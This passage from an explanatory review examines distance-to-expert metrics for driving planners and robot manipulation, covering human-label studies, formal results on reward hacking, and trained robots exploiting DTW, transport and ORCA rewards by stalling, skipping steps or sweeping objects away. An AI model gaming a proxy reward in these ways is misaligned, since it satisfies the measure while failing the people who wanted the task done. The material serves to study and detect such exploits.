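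Annotators saw the expert's trajectory and a planner's trajectory drawn over the same camera images, and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the planner's trajectory posed any additional threat. The standard was strict and also counted needless maneuvers and plausible future risks. AI agents then sorted the threats into 32 kinds based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the cases that the agents couldn't settle.

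Three of the five annotators for Poutine's plans were researchers on the project. They gave the same answer in 79 percent of scenes, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which is good agreement for such an open question. The two outsiders were less consistent, and so were two of the researchers until the team added more examples to the instructions. The labels show what people flag after learning this standard, which may be stricter than a typical passenger's.

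Sun and colleagues tested three planners. VMA is their own, Poutine is their reimplementation of the model described in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), and RAP is an end-to-end planner from another group. Every column except ADE gives the share of scenes without the problem named in its heading.

| Planner | ADE over 5 s (meters) | Any added threat | Collision threat | Poor driving quality |
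|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| VMA | 2.46 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| RAP | 2.62 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Poutine, the planner that stayed closest to the expert, added threats most often, while RAP, which had the largest displacement, had the fewest collision threats. About half of Poutine's flagged scenes involve poor driving quality, so the 65 percent figure is not a crash rate.

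The gap between Poutine and RAP is about 21 scenes out of 151, which is probably not chance. The exact reversal of the ranking is weaker evidence, since three planners would come out in reverse order by luck one time in six. Poutine and VMA also differ by only 2 centimeters in ADE, so ADE barely distinguishes them. The result is a solid counterexample to the idea that a lower ADE means safer driving, but it doesn't show that getting closer to the expert makes driving worse.

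Within a single planner's output, plans farther from the expert's added threats more often. The relation was clearer for errors measured over five seconds than over three, because many mistakes, such as ending up in the wrong lane before a turn, appear only late in the plan. The relation weakened when Sun and colleagues compared plans from different planners. The made-up example of the smooth but late driving system is a more extreme case of the same problem.

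RFS tracked the threat labels less well than displacement did. When Sun and colleagues divided plans into ten bins by RFS, 40 percent of those in the highest bin added a threat. They show three plans with a perfect 10:

- In one scene, the expert yields to a cyclist and the plan does not. Neither does the trajectory that Waymo's raters had scored 10.
- In another, the expert stands still for five seconds while the plan and the top-rated trajectory both creep into an intersection.
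- In a sharp left turn, a plan heads for the edge of the road but stays within the tolerance of a good trajectory.

Only the sharp turn is clearly a failure of the RFS formula. In the other two scenes, Waymo's raters gave full marks to behavior that FluidTest's annotators called a threat. The raters may have been careless, or the annotators may have been too ready to treat any difference from the expert as a risk.

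The design of the comparison also favors displacement, because a plan identical to the expert's can't add a threat relative to the expert, and a plan a few centimeters away is unlikely to add one. RFS has no such advantage because it doesn't use the expert's recorded path. FluidTest also gives no credit to a plan that is safer than the expert's, so it can't reveal cases where people would rather the car had done something else.

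Sun and colleagues argue that their labels identify hard scenes more reliably than the other measures. The scenes they flag for Poutine and RAP overlap by 73 percent, while the worst-scoring tenths of scenes for the two planners overlap by 56 percent under ADE and 25 percent under RFS. But they flag more than half of all scenes for each planner, and sets that large overlap heavily by chance.

### Choosing between two plans

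In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected direct choices between driving plans. They examined EPDMS, a rule-based score that multiplies penalties for faults such as collisions and running red lights by a weighted average of measures such as progress, lane keeping and comfort. Recorded human drivers average only about 0.90 out of 1 on EPDMS. They lose points, for instance, when they move over to pass a stopped vehicle or slow down out of caution.

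DriveCritic contains 5,730 pairs, each comparing the human driver's recorded path with a stock trajectory that makes a different trade-off. Only the 1,166 test pairs have human labels, all from the paper's main author, who discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. The training labels came from GPT-5 or from a rule that the human path always wins.

| Method | Agreement with the annotator |
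|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, without special training | 55.2% |
| Classifier trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic's own model | 76.0% |
| Always choosing the recorded path | 78.2% |

Song and colleagues didn't test ADE, so the last row isn't in their paper, but it follows from their counts. The annotator chose the recorded path in 608 of 663 pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, and in 304 of 503 pairs that differed only in progress. The recorded path has an ADE of zero from itself, so ranking by ADE would put it first every time and match the annotator in 78 percent of these pairs, slightly better than a vision-language model trained for the purpose.

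This is the best result for displacement error in any of these studies, and also the easiest to get. One expert annotator usually preferred the human driver's path to a stock alternative. A benchmark has to rank two plans when neither is the human's, and this result doesn't test whether ADE can do that. EPDMS also did badly partly because Song and colleagues picked scenes where it gave the recorded driver a poor score.

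In about 40 percent of the pairs that differed only in progress, the annotator preferred the faster alternative to the reference, even though the reference was a recording of a trained operator's driving. No measure of distance to the reference could have predicted those choices.

In *HPTP*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) studied choices in which neither option was the recorded path. Two forecasting models each predicted ten trajectories for a car. Rahimi and Alahi kept about 1,500 scenes in which all ten of one model's trajectories ended more than 5 meters from where the car did. Labelers picked the set of ten that looked more diverse while still following the rules of the road.

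A model with 44 hand-designed features predicted these choices 78.5 percent of the time. A network that learned from the scenes and trajectories without those features reached 69 percent, and a combination of the two reached 80 percent. The features included average and final displacement error, diversity, distance from the drivable road, and agreement with the road's direction. Rahimi and Alahi did not test displacement alone, so its contribution is unknown. Their labelers also judged sets of forecasts, in which variety is desirable, rather than single plans for a car to drive.

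### The human driver's score of 8.13

RFS can also grade the recorded drive. Rowe and colleagues did this for the validation scenes and got an average of 8.13. Other papers call this the human driver's score, though Waymo's recordings mix manual and automated driving. RFS compares the recorded path with three trajectories that people rated, so the score isn't a direct rating of the drive. The path can lose points because raters preferred another trajectory or because it lies outside the tolerance of all three, and the average doesn't distinguish between these cases.

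The figure still matters to anyone who treats the recording as the ideal, because a model that copied every recorded drive perfectly would have an ADE of zero to the recordings and an RFS of exactly 8.13 on these scenes. To get a higher RFS, a model has to depart from the recording in ways that raters prefer.

Some models now do score higher:

| What RFS graded | Scenes | RFS |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drive | Validation | 8.13 |
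| Poutine, before reinforcement learning | Validation | 8.12 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Validation, after training on the same ratings | 8.45 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 358 validation scenes | 8.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | The same 358 scenes, held out from training | 8.30 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | Test | 8.135 |
| DriveMA-4B | Test | 8.08 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | Test | 7.91 |

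The 8.135 that Seo and Joa reported in October 2026 is the best published test score. The human driver's 8.13 comes from different scenes, so the 0.005 difference doesn't show that the model drove better. Their 8.30 on held-out validation scenes is a fairer comparison, although they chose the best of four versions on those scenes and the recorded drive might not score exactly 8.13 on that subset. Still, the lead is fairly large, and even the model without their controller is ahead. These scores may soon be out of date because, according to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the leaderboards remain open even though Waymo isn't running a formal competition in 2026.

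A system that scores above the recorded drive's 8.13 produces plans closer to highly rated trajectories than the recorded drive was, but this does not show that people would rather ride with it. RAP and VMA score slightly above 8 on the test set, close to the recorded drive, yet FluidTest's annotators found that each added a threat to the recorded drive in about half of the scenes.

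## Training robots on the distance: how each metric is exploited in manipulation

Suppose that in one run out of a thousand, a robot fails but the distance metric gives it a perfect score. If engineers use the metric to grade a thousand runs of a finished system, this error shifts the average score by about a thousandth of the scale. In training, a robot that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce such a run at least once. Because training makes high-scoring behavior more common, the failure can then spread to nearly all runs.

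It is easy to see when a simulated robot arm exploits a distance metric, because its tasks usually come with a built-in test of success. Researchers can train the arm on the distance alone, then use the test to check whether it also succeeds at the task as the distance shrinks.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is *hackable* if it and the true reward rank some pair of behaviors in opposite orders. The paper proved that for any finite set of behaviors, some imperfect proxy is unhackable. But if the set includes every way a controller could randomize its actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank behaviors exactly as the true reward does or give all behavior the same score.

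A metric can rank individual runs in the same order as people do and still misrank a robot that randomizes between them. Suppose people value the on-pace run at 10, the offset run at 8 and the stalled run at 0, while a metric gives them 10, 5 and 0. A robot that is on pace 60 percent of the time and stalls the other 40 percent averages 6 on both scales. The metric places it above a robot that always produces the offset run, which scores 5, but people would place it below, because they value the offset run at 8. Training passes through many such mixtures as the robot improves. Skalse and colleagues also proved that the problem remains even among behaviors with a nearly perfect proxy score.

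Their theorems cover rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so they don't directly apply to DTW or transport, which are computed from the whole run. The mixing argument still works for these distances if the robot's score on the metric and people's rating of it are both averages over runs.

This definition is so strict that almost every distance is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Their example of a cleaning robot is more useful for choosing features. If three rooms matter equally and the reward leaves out one of them, no choice of rooms to clean reverses the true order. If it leaves out two, the robot gets more reward for cleaning the one remaining room than for cleaning the other two. In this example, leaving details out is safe only if the omitted details together matter no more than any single one that remains.

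Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a *base policy*, the behavior people had in mind when they chose the proxy. For a robot arm, it could be a controller trained to copy demonstrations. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the earlier one.

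Let r be the correlation, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the trained robot's situations have moved from those of the base policy. It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the robot spends all its time in half of the old situations, visiting each twice as often. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound doesn't apply if the robot reaches situations that the base policy never reached.

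A distance can therefore correlate well with success among runs that resemble the demonstrations and still be a dangerous reward. A controller that copies demonstrations rarely produces the reversed run, so that run hardly affects the correlation, but a controller trained to reduce the distance may produce it often.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory in five environments, none of which used a distance to an expert as the proxy. In all five, training on the proxy alone produced a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely. Penalizing departures from the situations the base policy usually encounters prevented this drop and improved on the base policy in every environment where they tried it. Penalizing changes in actions was less reliable, because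 small changes in action can add up to very different situations.

### Three distances, three ways to fail

Huey and colleagues constructed a counterexample for each of three distances and then trained simulated robots on them. The transport distance does not penalize steps taken in the wrong order. In a small grid world, an agent that visits the expert's locations in reverse gets as much reward as one that visits them in the right order. For the task of pushing a bottle with a stick, they show a transport coupling that matches early moments of the robot's run with late moments of the demonstration.

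DTW respects order but adds little distance when a robot waits at an early stage, as the stalled run did. During training, waiting can also be safer than trying. Suppose a robot on the line has reached 1 and can attempt the last move once, on its final step. Its DTW distance will be 0 if it succeeds, 3 if it fails and falls back to −1, and 1 if it stays put. Trying lowers the expected distance only if it succeeds more than two times in three, which a robot that is still learning the move can't do. On a task where the arm had to pull a lever, the DTW-trained robot got stuck partway in this way.

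TemporalOT, which limits transport to matching moments at similar points in the two recordings, pushes the robot to spend equal time on each frame of the demonstration. This causes problems when the robot shouldn't copy the expert's pace. In one demonstration, the expert latched onto a door handle and then opened the door very quickly. The trained robot moved slowly and ran out of time before the door was open.

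To measure these effects, Huey and colleagues used ten Meta-World tasks with one demonstration video each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. A 100-frame video would keep its first 20 frames but only 8 to 16 of the other 80. A robot that divides its time as the video does would therefore spend 56 to 71 percent of its run on the first fifth of the task.

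The results below are average returns. A return is the number of steps a robot spends in a successful state divided by the expert's number, so a robot that succeeds late scores low and one that succeeds sooner than the expert can score above 1. The task's own reward defined success, and nobody asked people which behavior they preferred.

| Training reward | Mistimed demonstrations | Well-timed demonstrations |
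|---|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Transport | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Threshold rule | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| ORCA, no pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The threshold rule counts a frame of the demonstration as completed when the robot gets close enough to it, then moves on to the next. The reward increases with the number of frames completed and the robot's closeness to the current frame. The rule outperformed all three distances when demonstrations were mistimed.

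Transport ignores order in both columns, so the lack of order can't by itself explain why its score fell from 0.47 to 0.04. A likelier cause is that transport requires the robot to spend the same share of its time on each stage as the reference does. DTW should handle changes of speed better, but its score also collapsed, possibly because speeding up the later stages left them with few frames, and skipping a stage with few frames adds little to the DTW distance.

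DTW did well, however, on a lifting task when Luu and colleagues used it to choose between recorded segments. In that study DTW compared behavior that already existed, whereas here the robot could search for new behavior that DTW scored too highly. The tasks and methods also differed.

### How ORCA rewards progress in order

Huey and colleagues designed *ORCA*, short for ordered coverage alignment, to close these loopholes. It treats every frame of the demonstration as a subgoal and estimates how fully the robot has covered them in order. For a demonstration with N frames, it works as follows:

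1. Compute how close the robot at step t is to frame j: P(t, j) = exp(−λ · d(x_t, r_j)). A perfect match gives 1, and λ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance.
2. Compute how well the robot has covered the first j frames so far: C(t, j) = max{ C(t−1, j), C(t, j−1) · P(t, j) }. The first term keeps credit that the robot has already earned. The second multiplies its coverage of the earlier frames by its present closeness to frame j.
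3. Pay the reward for step t: C(t, N−1) · P(t, N).

Coverage counts as 1 when there are no frames to cover and as 0 before the first step. The last step uses the robot's current closeness to the final frame, so the robot has to stay close to that frame to keep earning reward.

On the line, with the reference (0, 1, 2) and λ at 1, the stalled and reversed runs give these values:

| Run and steps | Position | Coverage of 0 | Coverage of 0, then 1 | Closeness to 2 | Reward per step |
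|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled, step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Stalled, steps 2 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Reversed, steps 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Reversed, steps 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Reversed, steps 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The reversed run starts at the final point, but its coverage of the earlier points is only 0.05, so it scores almost nothing there. Its total is 0.47, compared with 1.89 for the stalled run and 2.84 for the on-pace run. This ranks the runs correctly, whereas transport gave the reversed run a perfect score.

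However, the delayed run also totals 1.89. It completes the task but only on the last step, so it receives the full reward once. The stalled run receives partial credit five times for being fairly near the end. Huey and colleagues proved that, after the same earlier steps, a robot earns more at a given step by moving toward the next subgoal than by staying put, but this doesn't ensure that every finished run has a higher total than every unfinished one.

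Raising λ to 3 separates the delayed run, which scores 1.10, from the stalled run, which scores 0.25. But the offset run scores 0.18, so it ranks below the stalled run, as it did at a λ of 1. It scores low because it misses all three points by a little and ORCA multiplies the penalties. A long demonstration has many more frames to multiply, and a frame that the robot can never match lowers the reward for everything after it. Huey and colleagues list such unreachable subgoals as a limitation.

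### Pushing the bottle without the stick

In the bottle task, a robot trained only on ORCA exploited the metric in a different way, going straight for the bottle without grasping the stick. The arm already looked close to the stick at the start, so it had partial coverage of the grasping frames, and it could then get high coverage for the pushing frames.

A robot can earn more total reward by skipping the grasp. Suppose, for illustration, that a run has six steps and skipping the grasp multiplies the reward by 0.7. A robot that skips it and reaches the end of the task after two steps earns 0.7 on each of the other four, or 2.8 in total. A robot that grasps the stick first and reaches the end after four steps earns the full reward of 1 on each of the other two, or 2 in total. Making the distance more sensitive to whether the gripper holds the stick would lower the 0.7 and could remove the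 advantage of skipping the grasp.

Huey and colleagues instead trained the robot on TemporalOT for the first half of the steps and on ORCA for the second half. TemporalOT didn't solve the bottle task, but it made the robot spend time on each stage, and ORCA then refined that behavior into a quick grasp and push. With well-timed demonstrations, the return on this task rose from 0 without TemporalOT pretraining to 0.48 with it.

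Whether pretraining helps depends on how well the first reward works. Huey and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to move its arms into set positions while standing. TemporalOT almost entirely failed at this, and ORCA averaged about 63 successful steps without pretraining, compared with 43 with it. The paper's headline figure for these tasks is a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method, with TemporalOT's 6.55 as the baseline. However, ordinary transport scored 14.67 in the paper's full results, which makes the improvement about threefold.

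Even pretrained ORCA scored close to zero on three of the ten mistimed arm tasks. On other tasks, the robots that failed had often followed the general motion but missed a detail, such as lining up the gripper with the object. Huey and colleagues suspect the cause is the image features, which respond more to the position of the arm than to small details.

Bad features also made the humanoid's reward rise as the robot fell. Ordinary image encoders were too noisy, so the researchers trained a network to estimate the robot's joint positions from pictures. When the robot began to fall, the pictures no longer resembled the training data, and the network estimated that the robot was still upright. The researchers fixed this by adding a second network that detects unfamiliar images and scaling down the reward when it finds one.

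### Why later rewards can spoil the first step

A robot can also fail to learn an easy first step because it gets too much reward for imitating later ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, found this in a task where an arm must pick up a basketball and put it in a basket. A transport reward taught the arm to grasp quickly when the demonstration stopped after the grasp, but with the full demonstration, the arm learned to sweep the ball out of the camera's view and move its empty gripper to the basket.

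The robot sometimes lifted the ball while exploring, but then dropped it or failed to move it toward the basket, so the rest of the run looked unlike the demonstration. The sweeping run matched the demonstration less closely at first but more closely later, because the gripper followed the expert's route. The rewards from the many later steps outweighed the loss at the start.

Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the reward at step i by γ^(i−1), where γ is the *discount factor*. A low γ makes early rewards count for more. Suppose that sweeping costs 0.5 per step for the first 10 steps and 0.2 for the next 40, while lifting and then dropping the ball costs 0.1 and then 0.6. These are the discounted totals:

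| γ | Sweep the ball away | Lift the ball, then drop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −10.8 | −18.9 |
| 0.85 | −2.9 | −1.3 |

At 0.99, training favors sweeping. At 0.85, it favors lifting, and a robot that lifts the ball can then learn what to do next. But a γ that stayed at 0.85 would give the trip to the basket almost no weight. The method therefore raises γ as the robot improves:

1. For each frame of the robot's run, find the most similar frame in a demonstration and record its number.
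2. Find the longest subsequence of those numbers that keeps increasing. For 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, its length is 5.
3. Compare that length with the lengths obtained by matching demonstrations with one another. If it reaches 90 percent of the lowest of these over the first k + 1 steps, raise k by 1.
4. Set γ to 0.2^(1/k), so that the reward just after step k always has a weight of 0.2.

This gives a γ of 0.85 when the robot has mastered 10 steps and 0.98 when it has mastered 100. In the basketball task, γ stayed level while the robot was learning to grasp and lift the ball, then rose again.

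Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine Meta-World tasks with ten demonstrations each. It had the best final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster on every task except locking a door, where all the methods did poorly. It also beat each of four fixed discount factors and two preset schedules. They then added it to a different imitation method, which trains a network to distinguish the robot's behavior from the expert's and rewards the robot for behavior the network classifies as the expert's. This clearly helped on five of the nine tasks.

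The measure of progress was useful for setting γ but performed poorly as the reward, probably because it depends only on which expert frame is nearest. A robot can match every frame in order and still be too far from each one to complete the task.

Automatic discounting doesn't change the distance, so once γ is high, a robot that sweeps the ball away still earns the same misleading rewards for moving to the basket. The method works by getting the robot to learn something better than sweeping before γ rises. The problem can return if the robot can't learn the early step even with a low γ, or if the measure of progress wrongly counts that step as mastered.

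### Robot models trained to resemble a reference

More recent work applies similar rewards to *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models usually first learn by copying demonstrations. Two papers from late 2025 then train them further by rewarding similarity to a reference, but each uses a different reference. Both tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks.

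Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, apply displacement error to images instead of positions to compare a robot with an expert. Their model proposes 16 short action sequences from the same recorded starting image. A *world model*, a network trained to predict video from actions, then generates the frames each sequence would produce. The reward is minus the difference between those frames and the expert's at the same time steps, measured both pixel by pixel and with the features of a vision network.

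The choice of what to compare made a clear difference:

| What the reward compares | Average success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 86.6% |
| The model's actions with the expert's actions | 87.7% |
| Predicted video with predicted video of the expert's actions | 91.1% |

Comparing predicted video with the real recording gave a result between the last two. The best version runs the expert's actions through the same world model, so blur and other prediction errors appear in both videos and partly cancel. Otherwise the robot loses reward for prediction errors that its actions can't fix.

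The final stage took only 400 steps, not counting the 150,000 steps used to train the world model. The gains persisted when the researchers moved objects or changed the arm's starting position, but they were sometimes small. When the researchers made large changes to everything at once, the success rate rose from 34 to 37 percent.

This design gives the robot little room for exploits like sweeping the ball away, because each comparison covers a short sequence from a recorded starting point and a small imitation term keeps the model near the expert's actions. However, the expert remains the standard. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrations limits what the model can learn and that it may not discover strategies better than the expert's.

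*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own successes as the reference. In each round of training, the robot attempts the tasks and a built-in check identifies the runs that succeeded. A successful run gets a reward of 1, and a failed run gets a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how close it is to the nearest typical success. To measure that closeness, *SRPO* uses V-JEPA 2, a large model trained on video, to turn each whole run into a list of numbers.

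The starting model, trained on one demonstration per task, succeeded 48.9 percent of the time. After about 200 more training steps, it succeeded 99.2 percent of the time. We can't attribute all of this improvement to the distance, because the success check also guided the training. Other methods that rewarded only success had reached 96.9 and 98.0 percent, though they started from different models and one used extra camera views. The distance seems to have helped mainly by speeding up learning. In a direct comparison, the robot learned faster with it than with success alone, especially on long tasks, where early successes are rare.

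Fixing success at 1 also limits the damage an exploit can do, since no failure can outscore a success. But training reinforces runs that score above their group's average, so a convincing failure can still be reinforced early on, when few runs succeed. Suppose one run in eight succeeds, one convincing failure earns 0.8, and the other six earn 0.3 each. The average is 0.45, so training reinforces the convincing failure too. Once six runs in eight succeed and the two failures still earn 0.8 and 0.3, the average is 0.89 and training discourages the convincing failure.

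The choice of features again affected how far training got. Learning was very slow with a pixel comparison, and success leveled off at around 85 percent with ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder. Yet on successful runs, the ImageBind reward had a rank correlation of 0.96 with progress through the run, close to the 1.00 of the V-JEPA 2 reward. The two rewards differed more in how well they separated successes from failures, so checking them only on successful runs would have missed most of the difference.

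Fei and colleagues also used the reward on a real arm, training from recorded attempts at five tasks, including folding towels and wiping a whiteboard. They report average improvements of 66.8 and 86.7 percent over supervised training for two models. In simulation, the trained robot found routes and grip points that weren't in its single demonstration, so it wasn't merely copying, but nobody asked people whether they liked the new grips. If an early success involves squeezing a bag of chips, later runs are rewarded for resembling it.

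### Symptoms in logs and videos

The most general warning sign is a reward that keeps rising while success stays flat or falls. Success should be measured by a separate check that plays no part in the reward. Early improvement in both doesn't prove the reward is safe. Skalse and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, the proxy reward and the true reward could rise together for a long time before the true reward suddenly collapsed.

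Each exploit also leaves more specific traces:

| In the logs | In the videos | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| DTW pairs a long stretch of the run with one expert frame, and the cost jumps at the end | The robot reaches an early stage and waits | Waiting is nearly free |
| The transport coupling sends early steps to late expert frames | The robot does steps out of order or goes back and forth | The reward ignores order |
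| The TemporalOT coupling is almost diagonal, and many runs hit the time limit | The robot moves correctly but too slowly | The robot is copying the expert's share of time |
| Cost is high early in the run and low later | The arm follows the expert's route with an empty gripper | Later rewards outweigh a missed first step |
| ORCA's total rises while closeness to one early stage stays mediocre | The robot skips that stage and hurries to the end | Partial credit is too generous |
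| Reward jumps in images unlike the training data | The robot falls, or an object leaves the view | The features are unreliable there |

A few simple tests can confirm the cause. Engineers can score a good run with its frames in reverse order to see whether the reward depends on order. They can also freeze a run halfway and repeat the last frame to see how much waiting lowers the reward. For a task that involves an object, they can replay the expert's arm movements with the object removed. If the reward barely changes, it gives the robot little incentive to pick the object up.

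Watching videos of the failed runs with the highest rewards will usually reveal an exploit sooner than watching a random sample, which mostly shows typical behavior, because an exploit may still be rare when it first appears. Successful runs need watching too, preferably by people who compare them with runs from before training, since a success check won't detect that the robot now slams the cup down.

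## Training driving models on the distance, and what limits the damage

Driving has no test of success as complete as those for robot-arm tasks, because a car can reach its destination without a collision and still frighten its passengers. Researchers therefore judge trained driving models by benchmark scores, which can leave out the same aspects of good driving that the reward leaves out.

### Ranking simulated traffic without human labels

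Tian and Goel trained a model that simulates traffic. From one second of recorded traffic, it generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. They ranked the model's own simulations by their transport distance to the recording, using five features of each road user at each moment:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Whether it is in a collision | 10 |
| Distance to the edge of the road | 5 |
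| Smallest gap to another road user | 2 |
| Control effort | 1 |
| Speed | 1 |

Each road user has its own coupling with its own recording, and the distance for the scene is the sum of their costs.

None of these features is a position. Suppose again that the expert swerves left around a box in the road. A swerve to the right could match the expert's on all five features, while driving into the box would differ on the feature with the highest weight. This removes one of the worst faults of ADE. But a car that takes the wrong street at the expert's speed could also be a small distance from the expert.

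The rankings then supply pairs of simulations for training. For a simulation ξ, let

s(ξ) = α · Σ γ^t · log[ π(a_t) / π₀(a_t) ],

where π(a_t) is the probability that the tuned model gives to the actions at step t, π₀(a_t) is the probability under the starting model, and α and γ are constants. Training raises

P = exp(s(preferred)) / [exp(s(preferred)) + exp(s(unpreferred))],

which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If α and γ are 1, and the tuned model has doubled the probability of the preferred simulation and halved that of the other, P is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80 percent.

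### Lower displacement with lower realism

Tian and Goel repeated the training with ADE rankings to see whether the choice of distance mattered. They also tried copying the simulations closest to the recording, without using the bad ones. The displacement column gives best-of-K ADE, and higher realism scores are better.

| Training | Displacement | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.398 | 0.721 |
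| Pairs ranked by ADE | 1.379 | 0.714 |
| Pairs ranked by transport | 1.413 | 0.739 |
| Copying the closest by ADE | 1.392 | 0.715 |
| Copying the closest by transport | 1.428 | 0.723 |

Training on ADE rankings reduced displacement, as intended, but also reduced realism by 0.007. Training on transport rankings increased both displacement and realism, the latter by 0.018. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so a drop as small as 0.007 could be due to chance. The 0.018 gain is more convincing.

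The two measures don't have to conflict. SMART, a model about a hundred times larger, had both the lowest displacement (1.372) and the highest realism (0.761) in the comparison.

Copying preferred simulations helped much less than learning from pairs. It also made the unpreferred simulations more likely, probably because both kinds came from the same model and had much in common.

Nearly all of the gain from transport rankings came from the part of the realism score that measures how well simulated road users keep to the map. That part rose from 0.815 to 0.867, while the part for interactions rose from 0.778 to 0.786 and the part for motion fell from 0.417 to 0.415.

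Another experiment suggests why ADE helped so little. For each scene, Tian and Goel took 128 simulations from the starting model and ranked them by distance. They computed the realism of the closest 32, then of those ranked 2 to 33, and so on down the list. Realism rose as ADE fell until the simulations were reasonably realistic, after which a smaller ADE brought no significant improvement. The transport distance stayed informative for longer.

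This is a serious problem for training, because a model that has already learned from recorded driving produces mostly reasonable simulations. ADE can identify the bad ones, but training also requires a way to tell which of the reasonable ones are better.

The transport distance was useful only with suitable features:

| Features in the distance | Displacement | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.413 | 0.739 |
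| Collisions only | 1.527 | 0.724 |
| Progress only | 1.483 | 0.710 |
| Comfort only | 1.581 | 0.705 |

Tuning on only progress or only comfort made the model less realistic than the starting model, which Tian and Goel attribute to more collisions. Tuning on collisions alone made it slightly more realistic, perhaps because the starting model already drove fairly well but gave too little weight to collisions. The ablation did not test the distance to the road's edge alone, although the largest gain was in keeping to the map.

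### Why the recording should not always be the winner

A simpler way to make preference pairs is to treat the recording as preferred and every simulation as unpreferred. Tian and Goel tried this with the same number of pairs. Realism was 0.720, slightly below the starting model's, and displacement rose to 1.539.

The model had already learned to give recordings a high probability, so it could satisfy the new objective without learning which of its own simulations were better. It could also learn a difference between recordings and simulations that is a poor guide to which simulations are better. Tian and Goel trained a separate network to tell the two apart, and the network was right 83 percent of the time. But it relied heavily on smoothness, because recorded cars move smoothly and simulated ones sometimes zigzag. It gave a humanlike scene with zigzagging cars a 19 percent chance of being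 preferred, and gave a scene in which cars got stuck on the road an 88 percent chance.

Comparing simulations with one another avoids this shortcut because they all come from the same source, but it still relies on the distance to rank them correctly.

Another option is to have a vision-language model pick the preferred trajectories, as *VL-DPO* (2026) does. A plan that departs from the recording can then, in principle, be preferred. Whether this helps depends on how closely the model's choices match human ones. In Song and colleagues' driving pairs, even a specially trained vision-language model matched the annotator slightly less often than always choosing the recorded path would have. Labels from a vision-language model therefore need to be tested against human choices, just as a distance does.

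### What the realism score can show

The realism score comes from a Waymo benchmark for simulated traffic. The model simulates each scene 32 times, and the benchmark estimates from those simulations how probable the recorded outcome is. Suppose the recorded car was moving at 9 meters per second at some moment. If 24 of the 32 simulated cars were moving at 8 to 10 meters per second, the recorded speed gets a probability of 0.75, compared with about 0.06 if only two were.

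This is a sensible test for a traffic simulator, which should reproduce bad driving as often as it happens. If a recorded driver follows too closely, a realistic simulation will sometimes do the same. A passenger wouldn't want an automated car to copy that driver, so a higher realism score is only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

The score also uses the same features as the transport distance. Tian and Goel point out that the calculations differ, because the transport distance compares a single simulation with the recording, while the score measures how probable the recording is given all the simulations. But a model that learns to match the recording's distances to the road's edge will tend to do better on both. ADE doesn't have this advantage, so the experiment can't show that people would also favor the transport rankings.

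In Tian and Goel's timing study, people ranked pairs by realism, but the paper doesn't report how often those rankings matched the distance. That comparison would have been the paper's most useful evidence for anyone interested in preference.

### Drifting too far on too few rankings

Even with the transport rankings, tuning made the model less realistic when there were few rankings per training scene. Tuning improved realism only as the number of rankings grew.

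Tian and Goel studied this by measuring how far the tuned model had drifted from the starting model, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. It is 0 when two models give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. If a model used to brake half the time in a situation and now brakes 90 percent of the time, the divergence for that choice is about 0.37.

With an average of half a ranking per training scene, the model drifted and got worse. With more rankings, the same amount of drift produced a larger gain, but realism eventually fell if the drift continued. The best limit on drift therefore depends on how much preference data there is, and a limit copied from another project may be too high for a smaller dataset.

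More rankings can correct errors caused by having seen too few scenes, but an error in the distance itself would recur in every new ranking. Tian and Goel measured the damage with a score that shares the distance's features, so their curve probably misses some of the damage.

### ADE and RFS as rewards

Other researchers use displacement directly as the reward, without forming pairs. The usual method samples a group of plans for one scene and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

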